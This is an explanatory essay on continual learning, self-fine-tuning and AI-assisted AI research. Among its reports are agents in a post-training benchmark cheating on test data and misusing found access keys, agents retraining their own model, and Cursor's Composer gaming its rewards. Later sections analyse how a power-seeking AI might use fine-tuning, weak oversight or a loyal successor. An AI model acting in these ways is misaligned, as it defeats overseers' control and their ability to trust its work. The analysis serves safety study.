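An ordinary transformer has parts that adapt to every token and parts that never change after training, with nothing in between. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) replaced the fixed parts with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Over a million tokens, a block that updates every 500 tokens will change 2,000 times, while one that updates every 50,000 will change 20 times. The fast block picks up new material quickly, and the slow one keeps older knowledge after the fast one has overwritten it.

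The researchers converted Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights to this design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models then learned to sort customer queries and encyclopedia entries into a growing set of categories more accurately than the other methods tested. In another test, a model studied Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, before translating from both. An ordinary model did well on either language alone but lost most of that ability when it studied both in turn. With three extra levels of memory, the new design almost matched the ordinary model's results on each language alone.

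Behrouz and colleagues also trained a version called Hope from scratch, without the attention mechanism that lets a transformer look back at its exact input. At 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for a transformer. But when it had to find one of several items hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, Hope succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 61% for the transformer. A version that kept attention did about as well as the transformer. The experiments concern long inputs and sequences of categories, so they don't show whether the design would help an agent over months of work.

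### Keeping the ability to learn

Rich Sutton calls forgetting curable, and the method he cites most often is continual backpropagation. It was built for a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes bad at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two others, and so on for thousands of tasks. In the group's earlier *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy on the newest task fell from 89% near the start to 77% by the 2,000th task, about what a far simpler network achieves.

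Continual backpropagation adds one step to ordinary training. It keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is:

u_new = 0.99 u_old + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and the w are the weights on its outgoing connections. Every so often, the software gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb the rest of the network. It then leaves the unit alone for a while so that it has time to become useful. In one experiment this happened about once every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

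Networks that used the method stayed able to learn through thousands of picture tasks, and a simulated four-legged robot kept relearning how to walk as the floor's friction changed. But the picture tests measured performance only on the newest task, and in another test Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old categories so that forgetting would not affect the result. Their experiments are therefore weak evidence that the method prevents forgetting.

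The second part of Sutton's proposed cure is a separate step size for each weight, so that new examples barely change most of the network. A model would have to learn these step sizes as it trains, and Javed doesn't think developers could add them to an existing model. Testing the whole cure on a language model would mean training one from scratch. Experiments with continual backpropagation still mainly use small systems such as robot controllers, as in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026).

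### Learning from what the user says next

A model needs to know what to learn, even if it never forgets anything. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the training signal from whatever follows the model's action, such as a user's reply, an error message or a passed test. A second model reads this reaction and votes on whether the action was good, bad or unclear. If the reaction contains a usable correction, the second model also condenses the correction into a short hint.

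The votes feed ordinary reinforcement learning. The hints feed a method called on-policy distillation, in which the model acts as its own teacher. The software adds the hint to the original request and checks how likely the model would now be to write each word of the answer it gave. For each word, the training signal is roughly

log p(word | request and hint) − log p(word | request)

cut off at −1 and +1 so that a single word can't dominate. Suppose the invoicing assistant opened its draft with "Total", to which it had given a probability of 0.5, and the hint "split the bill by phase" lowers that to 0.05. The difference is log(0.05 / 0.5) ≈ −2.3, which the software cuts to −1. Training then makes that opening less likely even when the hint is absent.

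Wang and colleagues tested this with a model with 4 billion weights and three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table gives the average number of sessions before the model's first reply met the user's wishes three times in a row.

| Method | Three users share a model | One model per user |
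|---|---|---|
| Weight updates from votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Weight updates from votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Weight updates from hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes kept by Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Notes kept by Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Updating the weights was no faster than keeping notes for a single user. It was clearly faster only when three users shared a model, which is modest support for pooled learning. Wang and colleagues suspect it was faster there because the three preferences were related. A human assistant would need to be told "no bold text or numbered lists" about once. The comparison counts only sessions, so it doesn't show whether the model got worse at anything else.

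### When a model improves and when it decays

Ten sessions are too few to show what happens when errors build up. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulated working lives, some a year long. In most of them, a model with 0.6 billion weights handled 30 requests a day in WebShop, an imitation online store. Each night, software trained an adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted and on recent lessons from earlier nights. The model then attempted 50 test requests that were never used in training. It scored about 13 out of 100 before any training.

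| Who chose the lessons | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The store's true result | 63 |
| The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 23 |
| The model itself, without them | 27 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

The models that judged their own work improved quickly at first. Those that didn't see the user's words averaged 55 after a week, then lost about half of that over the next week. Kongsilp let five models that did see the user's words run for a year. They peaked at 52 around the sixth day, fell back to near their starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5. The one model that learned from true results for a year finished at 61. Three adapter designs meant to protect old lessons did not stop the decline.

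The model learned a simple skill, which was to stop browsing and complete a purchase. It did so on 19% of the exam requests before training and on 99% after two weeks of training on true results. The products it bought matched the requests no better than before.

Kongsilp then had a separate frozen model judge each attempt from the user's reaction, and made the simulated users behave more like real people. Three of five lives collapsed after the first night because the judge had scored polite disappointment as approval. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers and the agent bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave the attempt full marks, so the agent trained on a failure as if it were a success.

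A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of such give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. Four of the five lives that used this judge reached 53 to 60 by day 14, close to those that learned from true results, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of their lessons were sound. Kongsilp does not know why. These models received about two lessons a day, while those that learned from true results received about twenty. Giving the models that learned from true results only two a day would test whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline.

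A little arithmetic shows why the first nights are so dangerous. If the model succeeds at a share p of its attempts, and the judge accepts a share a of the successes and a share f of the failures, then

share of bad lessons = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pa)

If a judge accepts half of a model's successes and 3% of its failures, 35% of the lessons are bad when the model succeeds 10% of the time, but only 4% are bad when it succeeds 60% of the time. In Kongsilp's experiments, seven lives with a separate judge learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six ended with scores of 3 or below. Across 97 two-week lives, those with more failures among their lessons ended with lower scores (a correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures.

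The stricter judge did worst when users didn't know what had happened. In a customer-service test called τ²-bench, customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking, and 80% of the conversations the judge accepted had failed. A model with 1.7 billion weights went from completing 23% of its exam tasks to 4% in thirty days. Even lessons based on true results lowered the overall score, to 13%. Most of those lessons concerned airline bookings, where the model improved from 28% to 35%, but its success on phone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Each figure comes from three lives, with no untrained model for comparison, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

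An AI trying to gain influence inside an institution would often be in the same position as the τ²-bench agent. An official may thank it for advice that turns out badly a year later, and training on those thanks might make it worse. An AI learning to break into networks has less of this problem because it soon finds out whether it got in. Larger models would probably judge better than Kongsilp's, but size alone may not be enough. A 32-billion-weight model that labelled reactions for these experiments mislabelled about half of the sarcastic ones as approval.

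### Model sizes and numbers of examples

None of these experiments used a frontier model. AI companies may have run larger tests without publishing them.

| Method | Largest model tested | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion weights | 64 paraphrases of each fact |
| Nested Learning | 8 billion | 15 billion tokens of conversion, then about 143 examples per encyclopedia topic |
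| Votes and hints from users | 32 billion | 12.5 sessions on average to learn a preference |
| Nightly adapter training | 1.7 billion | As few as 1 to 7 lessons for a short routine |
| Continual backpropagation | Small image networks and a simulated robot | 1,200 pictures, each seen 250 times, per task |

Nobody ran people through the same tests, but most of these figures are far above what a person would need. Someone who has seen a few cats and houses does not need 300,000 viewings to tell them apart. The nightly adapter sometimes needed only a handful of successful purchases, but the training software went over each lesson repeatedly, and anyone who had shopped online would already know to press the button. The larger model did not learn faster in *OpenClaw-RL*, where the 32-billion-weight model needed slightly more sessions than the 4-billion-weight one.

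### The overhang argument

In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche draws the bolder conclusion from some of this research that developers may already have most of the pieces they need, and that combining them could suddenly improve AI systems. He argues that a language model knows more than any person and can learn quickly from its context, but lacks a way to store what it learns there in its weights. Hope provides one on a small scale, as does Titans, an earlier Google design with a memory network that changes its own weights during use whenever an input is surprising. Knoche thinks AGI may arrive sooner than people expect if such designs scale.

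Knoche acknowledges that the largest Titans experiment used a model with only 760 million weights. He also notes that serving a model is cheap partly because thousands of users share one set of weights, while an 8-billion-weight model that differed for every customer would need about 16 gigabytes of storage for each. He therefore expects the first uses to be updates that many users share, or custom models for companies that already pay more than $200,000 a year for a senior engineer.

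One reader replied that the bottleneck is data. Developers train models on books and documents, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so even a suitable design might never learn how to use its memory. Collecting such records would be expensive, and reinforcement learning could teach the skill only slowly. Seth Herd answered that deployment supplies experience to learn from, but agreed that examples of learning to learn are scarce. He also warned that fine-tuning on selected experiences causes heavy interference, though a removable adapter might limit the damage.

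Frequent updates also have a drawback that better memory designs would not remove. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for a released model to keep learning, argues that the main drawback of doing so is usually that every test and review of the old weights no longer applies, rather than the computing time. *RADE* (2026) recommends changing the weights only occasionally, once a pattern has proved stable, and checking for lost abilities each time.

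Kongsilp's results suggest a more basic objection, which is that a better memory would preserve false information as well as true. Titans and Hope are ways to store experience, and what Titans stores depends largely on how surprising it is. A false delivery date can be as surprising as a true one. The argument is therefore most convincing for work such as programming and much of AI research, where tests can show which of the model's attempts succeeded.

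## AI systems that fine-tune themselves or train their successors

Software picked the lessons that Kongsilp's models trained on every night, and a person fixed the training settings. An AI system that can write code could do both jobs and arrange its own fine-tuning. It could instead help its developer build the next model, leaving its own weights unchanged. Self-directed fine-tuning has so far happened mostly in small experiments, while AI companies now depend on AI help to build new models.

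### A model that writes its own lessons

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, described a method called SEAL. When the model receives new material, it writes what the researchers call a self-edit, which consists of training examples, training settings such as the step size, or both. Ordinary software then fine-tunes the model accordingly:

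θ′ = SFT(θ, self-edit)

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then test the updated model, θ′. If the self-edit helped, they train the model to write more self-edits like it, and if not, they discard it. Writing the self-edits that the model learns from is part of the update rule U, so SEAL improves that part of U, although people designed the rest.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights read a short passage and listed some of its implications. After fine-tuning on the list, it had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it again.

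| What the model trained on | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own list, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own list, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model learned almost nothing from training on the passage alone. After two rounds of practice, the lists it wrote were at least as useful for training as those written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But the model could already answer questions about the passage when the passage was in its context, so saving the passage in a file would have been simpler.

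The other experiment used visual puzzles and a model with 1 billion weights. Each self-edit was a choice from a menu of training settings and ways to vary the example puzzles (such as rotating them), so the model did not have to invent a way to learn, which would be much harder. After practice, 72.5% of the model's self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test had eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5% is 29 of 40 attempts. The researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings, and settings chosen by people solved all of them.

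SEAL did not solve forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. Its performance never collapsed completely, and the researchers had not rewarded the model for remembering, so a reward that penalised forgetting might help.

Testing a self-edit is also slow, because the software has to fine-tune a model and examine it each time. This took 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of practice with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage make

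2 × 50 × 5 = 500 tests

or between four and six hours if they run one after another. Each test would cost far more with a frontier model.

For work like invoicing, the need for a test is a bigger obstacle than the cost. A rejected invoice doesn't come with questions and known answers, as every passage did. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the material in front of it. That might work for facts in a text, but using it for the model's judgements about its own work would bring back the problem Kongsilp found, where models that graded themselves improved for about a week and then declined.

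*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit much more broadly, as any program by which a system changes itself to do better later, which can include gathering new data or rewriting the harness. Its experiments still limited the model to producing training data and settings, as SEAL did, because the full range of programs is too large to search. The 27-billion-weight model that edited some of its own weights in 2026 shows that self-directed updates can work at a larger size.

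### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether strong AI agents could do post-training, the stage that turns a program that merely continues text into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small base model, with up to 4 billion weights, and has ten hours on a single high-end graphics chip to improve the model's score on one test. It has internet access but gets no starter code or training data. The benchmark uses four base models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice.

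In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to write short Python functions. It wrote a filter to keep the test questions out of its training data, then began training on 203,178 examples. Nearly six hours later, the training run hit a time limit. Opus cut the examples to 20,000 and finished a smaller run, which raised the model's score from 0% to 28.7%. With the time it had left, it trained on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. The whole attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

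In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions that their developers had post-trained. The gain over 7.5% overstates what the agents achieved, because the untrained models reached 18.1% when the researchers showed them a few worked examples. Much of what the agents taught the models may have been how to answer in the expected format.

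By November, newer agents had come much closer to the developers' results. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports these scores for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Who did the post-training | Overall | Function calling | Creative writing | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 19.9% | 0% | 7.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5% | 46.0% | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3% | 0% | 28.5% | 34.9% |
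| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 37.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 13.6% | 27.5% |
| The model's developer | 44.8% | 84.0% | 49.2% | 29.6% |

We can measure progress by how much of the distance between the untrained model and the developer's version the best agent covered:

March: (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) ≈ 36%

November: (36.5 − 4.5) / (44.8 − 4.5) ≈ 79%

The March figure averages four base models and the November figure covers one, so some of the increase may come from the choice of model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than any in the table.

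The comparison with developers favors the agents because they trained a separate model for each test, whereas a developer has to produce a single model that handles every kind of request. But the agents were also at a disadvantage, because they had ten hours of chip time and official post-training takes thousands.

The next step is to train agents specifically for this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many post-training tasks and record agents' attempts at them, so that developers can train the skill into a model's weights. An AI trained this way would be better at training other AIs, and perhaps at training a copy of itself.

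Some agents in *PostTrainBench* cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a finished model they had downloaded as their own, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Another model checked for rule-breaking, and cheating runs received the untrained model's score. Rank and colleagues conclude that such agents need careful containment. These agents were training small models that nobody relied on, but the same behavior would be much more serious in an agent training its successor.

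None of these agents worked on its own weights. But in September 2026 the security company Irregular reported that agents doing routine maintenance may retrain the model they run on and deploy the new version. An agent can do this without seeking power if it has access to the training software and retraining looks like a sensible way to finish the job.

### How much of AI research AI now does

The best public data on AI building AI come from Anthropic, which has an interest in making its products look good but has also published some unfavorable results about them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates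 the gain in productivity, since more code isn't always more progress. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with AI as they would without it, which Anthropic thinks is also somewhat too high.

Claude performs best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4x speed-up.

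In another experiment, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the performance gap between training with weak supervision and training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

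Deciding what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic went through records of researchers working with Claude and found 129 moments when the researcher took a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5's idea was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

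These moments were ones where the human choice was known to be weak. On 127 others where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If w is the share of decisions in which the human choice is weak, the model would win half of all decisions when

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.5, so w ≈ 0.68

On these figures, Claude would be the better guide overall only if researchers chose badly about two-thirds of the time. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion, and the figures are for a model from April.

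A large share of the work also doesn't translate directly into speed. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing by which the part of a process that hasn't sped up limits the whole. If AI does a share p of the work k times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does 80% of the work (p = 0.8) 10 times as fast (k = 10), the whole process runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the process would run only 5 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

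Outside evidence suggests a smaller overall effect than the engineers estimated, though still a large one. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR takes no payment for such work, but readers can't check most of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

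In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same document that the factor was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

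Google DeepMind reports a similar trend but has not published comparable figures. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in November that AI systems' help in building their successors had been a major factor in the quality and quick release of the Gemini 4 models. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that the systems help design models, generate training data and find faults. Faisal also notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

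### A proposed speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, he proposed principles for legislation that included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human involvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

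Under the limit, a company that finished a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at improving future ones, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow. Anthropic has also delayed the first large training stage of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January.

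Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland used the group's forecasting model to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
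| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He expects the six-week training delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. All these figures are medians of wide ranges. They are small because the company can keep working during a wait with its previous model, which may be nearly as good. Lifland supports the idea but would make the wait longer, and would prefer to pause AI research and development while governments negotiate.

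The proposal leaves unclear what counts as a new model. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. A company that changed its model slightly every night might never produce a version "significantly" better than the last one, even if the model became far better over the year.

### Weekly and daily fine-tuning

The developer in *AI 2027* moves from weekly to daily retraining, and much of the new training data comes from the model itself. The AI is never finished, and each day's version is in a small way the successor to the previous day's.

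Such a routine would narrow the gap between retraining and learning on the job. If the invoicing assistant made its £10,000 mistake on a Tuesday, yearly releases would leave it making the same mistake for months. Weekly fine-tuning could correct it by the following Tuesday, and daily fine-tuning by Wednesday. A note telling the assistant about the mistake would be enough until then. As the interval shrinks, notes have to hold fewer corrections, and at some point it stops mattering to the client whether the model learns or its developer keeps replacing it.

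Training new versions more often would not remove the risks of forgetting and learning false lessons, but a large developer could reduce both by pooling records from many customers and testing each version before using it.

Nobody outside the companies knows how close they are to such a routine. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, an average of one every 12 days. These were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the releases are not evidence that Google retrained one model on its own experience that often.

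In *AI 2027*, the developer runs the updates. If the AI wrote its own training data, as in SEAL, it would have much more influence over how each day's update changed it.

### What an AI seeking power would gain

Both routes need computing power, access to weights and time. For small models, computing power is the easiest of these to get. Rank and colleagues put the chip time for one ten-hour attempt at no more than about $30. An AI with a little money could get a specialist assistant without changing its own weights, by downloading an open model and training it for one narrow purpose, such as writing persuasive messages in a particular style. An assistant of that size would be far too weak to run a takeover, and training anything close to a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is hard to use unnoticed.

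Access to its own weights is harder for an AI to get because Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve it. An AI that the company has asked to help with training already has that access and the computing power, though it has to work under supervision. But as AI does more of the work, it also does more of the supervising. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged. If one copy of Claude misses an error, another may miss it too, as with Claudius and its manager.

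Even a fast fine-tuning run takes too long to finish during a conversation, so an AI trying to win over a general would have to rely on its context and notes. Fine-tuning would help more with broad skills it could practise beforehand, such as negotiating or hiding evidence of its actions.

Training a new model takes even longer. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older forum post, lists the need to retrain models from scratch and the cost of large experiments as possible limits on automated AI research, but concludes that neither is decisive and that software progress could still become perhaps ten times as fast. This is plausible for research, where more computation allows more experiments, but faster software progress would help less with learning about people and institutions. As Anthropic puts it, more intelligence "can't turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend", so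 even a successor that was much better at learning would still have to meet the people it needed to know.

However, the successor could need far fewer meetings. A frozen model would have to help build such a successor only once, and much of the work would be research its developer had asked for.

### Whether a successor would share its maker's aims

An AI with its own aims would have a reason to hesitate before building a more capable successor. People don't yet know how to make sure that a new AI has the goals they intend, and the AI would have the same problem. *On the adolescence of technology*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the argument that an AI clearly smarter than humans would recognise this danger. Unless it could solve the problem properly, it would postpone full recursive self-improvement to avoid ending up powerless itself. The argument is only partly reassuring, because its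 proponent still expects such an AI to overtake people in every ability it could safely improve.

How strong the deterrent is depends on what the AI could achieve without a successor. Suppose that it has a chance P₁ of getting what it wants by itself, that a successor would have a chance P₂ of gaining control, and that the successor has a probability q of sharing its aims. If it counts any other outcome as failure, building the successor is the better bet when

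q × P₂ > P₁, or q > P₁ / P₂

A weak AI with a 2% chance of success by itself should build a successor with a 50% chance if q is above 4%. An AI that already had a 60% chance, and could build a successor with a 90% chance, would need q to be above 67%. Judging by these invented numbers, the deterrent seems to work best on AIs that are already dangerous and does little to stop a weaker one from gambling on a successor.

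Refusing may not help the AI either, since its developer will train a new model anyway. An AI that expects its developer to replace it in three months might prefer a successor it has influenced. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a developer relies on an AI for research, and the AI plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Such an AI might also understand the training process better than the people checking it.

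Gradual fine-tuning could look safer to an AI than building something new, because each version would be almost the same as the last. Small changes can still add up. If each daily update had a 0.1% chance of changing its aims in a way that mattered, the chance that they survived a year would be

0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 69%

Anthropic also worries, on people's behalf, that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors. Experiments can test how well safe behaviour survives further training, but an AI's private aims might survive it better or worse than the behaviour its developer trained into it.

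The deterrent also depends on the AI caring about the distant future. An agent that just wants to finish its task, the simpler motive METR described, has no reason to worry about what its successor will want. It may train a new model if that looks like the quickest way to finish.

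## Products that learn from use and the commercial pressure behind them

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, can release a new version of its own model every five hours, trained on how programmers reacted to the previous one. This is more frequent than the daily retraining imagined in *AI 2027*. Most other products that seem to learn from their users only store text about them, though S&P Global (2026) describes the belief that generative AI learns on the job as common.

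### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor first tried the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and a programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion almost at once. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer has a chance p of accepting, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

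0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The model therefore learns to show nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to help. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next update.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed:

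0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

Most of the benefit came from sparing programmers bad suggestions.

Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks, gets less obvious verdicts. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026:

1. Programmers use the current version, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
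2. The software gathers billions of tokens of these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and starts collecting responses to it.

Cursor trains its model on data from real programmers because simulating a user is much harder than simulating a computer. Collecting data and updating the model quickly matters because the training works best on data from the version being updated. Older data makes the training more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a very large batch of data.

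In an A/B test on live users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. Dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These improvements are small but useful for a company with so many users. Cursor doesn't say how many updates they took.

All of Composer's users share one model, so this is pooled learning in a commercial product, and it teaches the model what suits programmers in general. If one firm had an unwritten rule like the £10,000 limit on invoices, a correction about it would be a few words among billions of tokens. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to learning on the job. It also expects that as agents work alone for hours at a time, programmers will give feedback less often, but on a finished piece of work.

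### How Composer gamed its rewards

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One relied on the commands it writes to read files or run programs, which must be in the correct format. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to write an invalid command when it was likely to fail at the task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

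In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often the right thing to do, but nothing in the reward limited it, and Composer's rate of editing would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed in its monitoring and changed the reward.

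Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk with live users than in simulated training, but also harder to get away with, because people who want their work done will object. But users can object only to faults they can see. A programmer has no reason to complain about a sensible question, and if code fails a year later, the model will already have been rewarded for it.

Kongsilp's small models collapsed after training on bad lessons, but Composer did not. It was already good at its work, so mistakes probably made up a smaller share of what its users approved. Its lessons also came from many people, and Cursor could discard any version that did badly in testing.

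### Training a model for one customer

Prime Intellect sells tools that let a firm run a similar cycle itself. On its Lab platform, the customer supplies tasks, the software in which the model will attempt them, and a way to score the results. Lab then trains a low-rank adapter for one of 14 open models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The customer deploys the adapter, collects more results and trains again. According to Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab*, customers ran more than 10,000 training jobs on the platform before its full release in 2026.

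The training changes weights, but only those in that customer's adapter, and only when the customer starts a new training job. For the invoicing firm, the tasks could be old bills, scored on whether the assistant split them correctly. Someone would have to build this exercise, which is the kind of separate training pipeline that Patel thought impractical for every small task. Lab's sample job, which teaches a very small model to reverse text, allows up to 100 updates with 128 attempts each, or 12,800 attempts in all.

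Many jobs have no simple score for how well they were done. ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning for Production Agents Without Verifiable Rewards* describes how Prime Intellect creates one from records of real use, simulations and other models' judgments. This lets a firm train on a wider range of work, but it also brings back the risk that polite responses will be scored as successful when they are not.

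Larger companies sell something similar. Google's Vertex AI service lets customers train adapters for Gemini, according to Transformer, which adds that adapters work for small changes but not for large new skills.

### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic have put most of their visible effort into memory stored as text. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, mainly saved facts when a user asked it to. Users found that ChatGPT still forgot whatever it hadn't saved, and the saved facts went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reviews past conversations and selects what to keep.

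OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced a much more capable version of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. It combines many conversations into one description of the user and revises it as time passes, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work and travel. Users can read a summary and correct it. Offering this to free users became affordable after OpenAI cut the computing power required to about a fifth.

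Anthropic also uses the word "dream" for a business feature, which it announced on 6 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reads the records of a customer's agents, looks for repeated mistakes and successful methods, and rewrites the agents' shared memory, so that one agent's experience can help the others. The customer can let the changes take effect automatically or approve them first.

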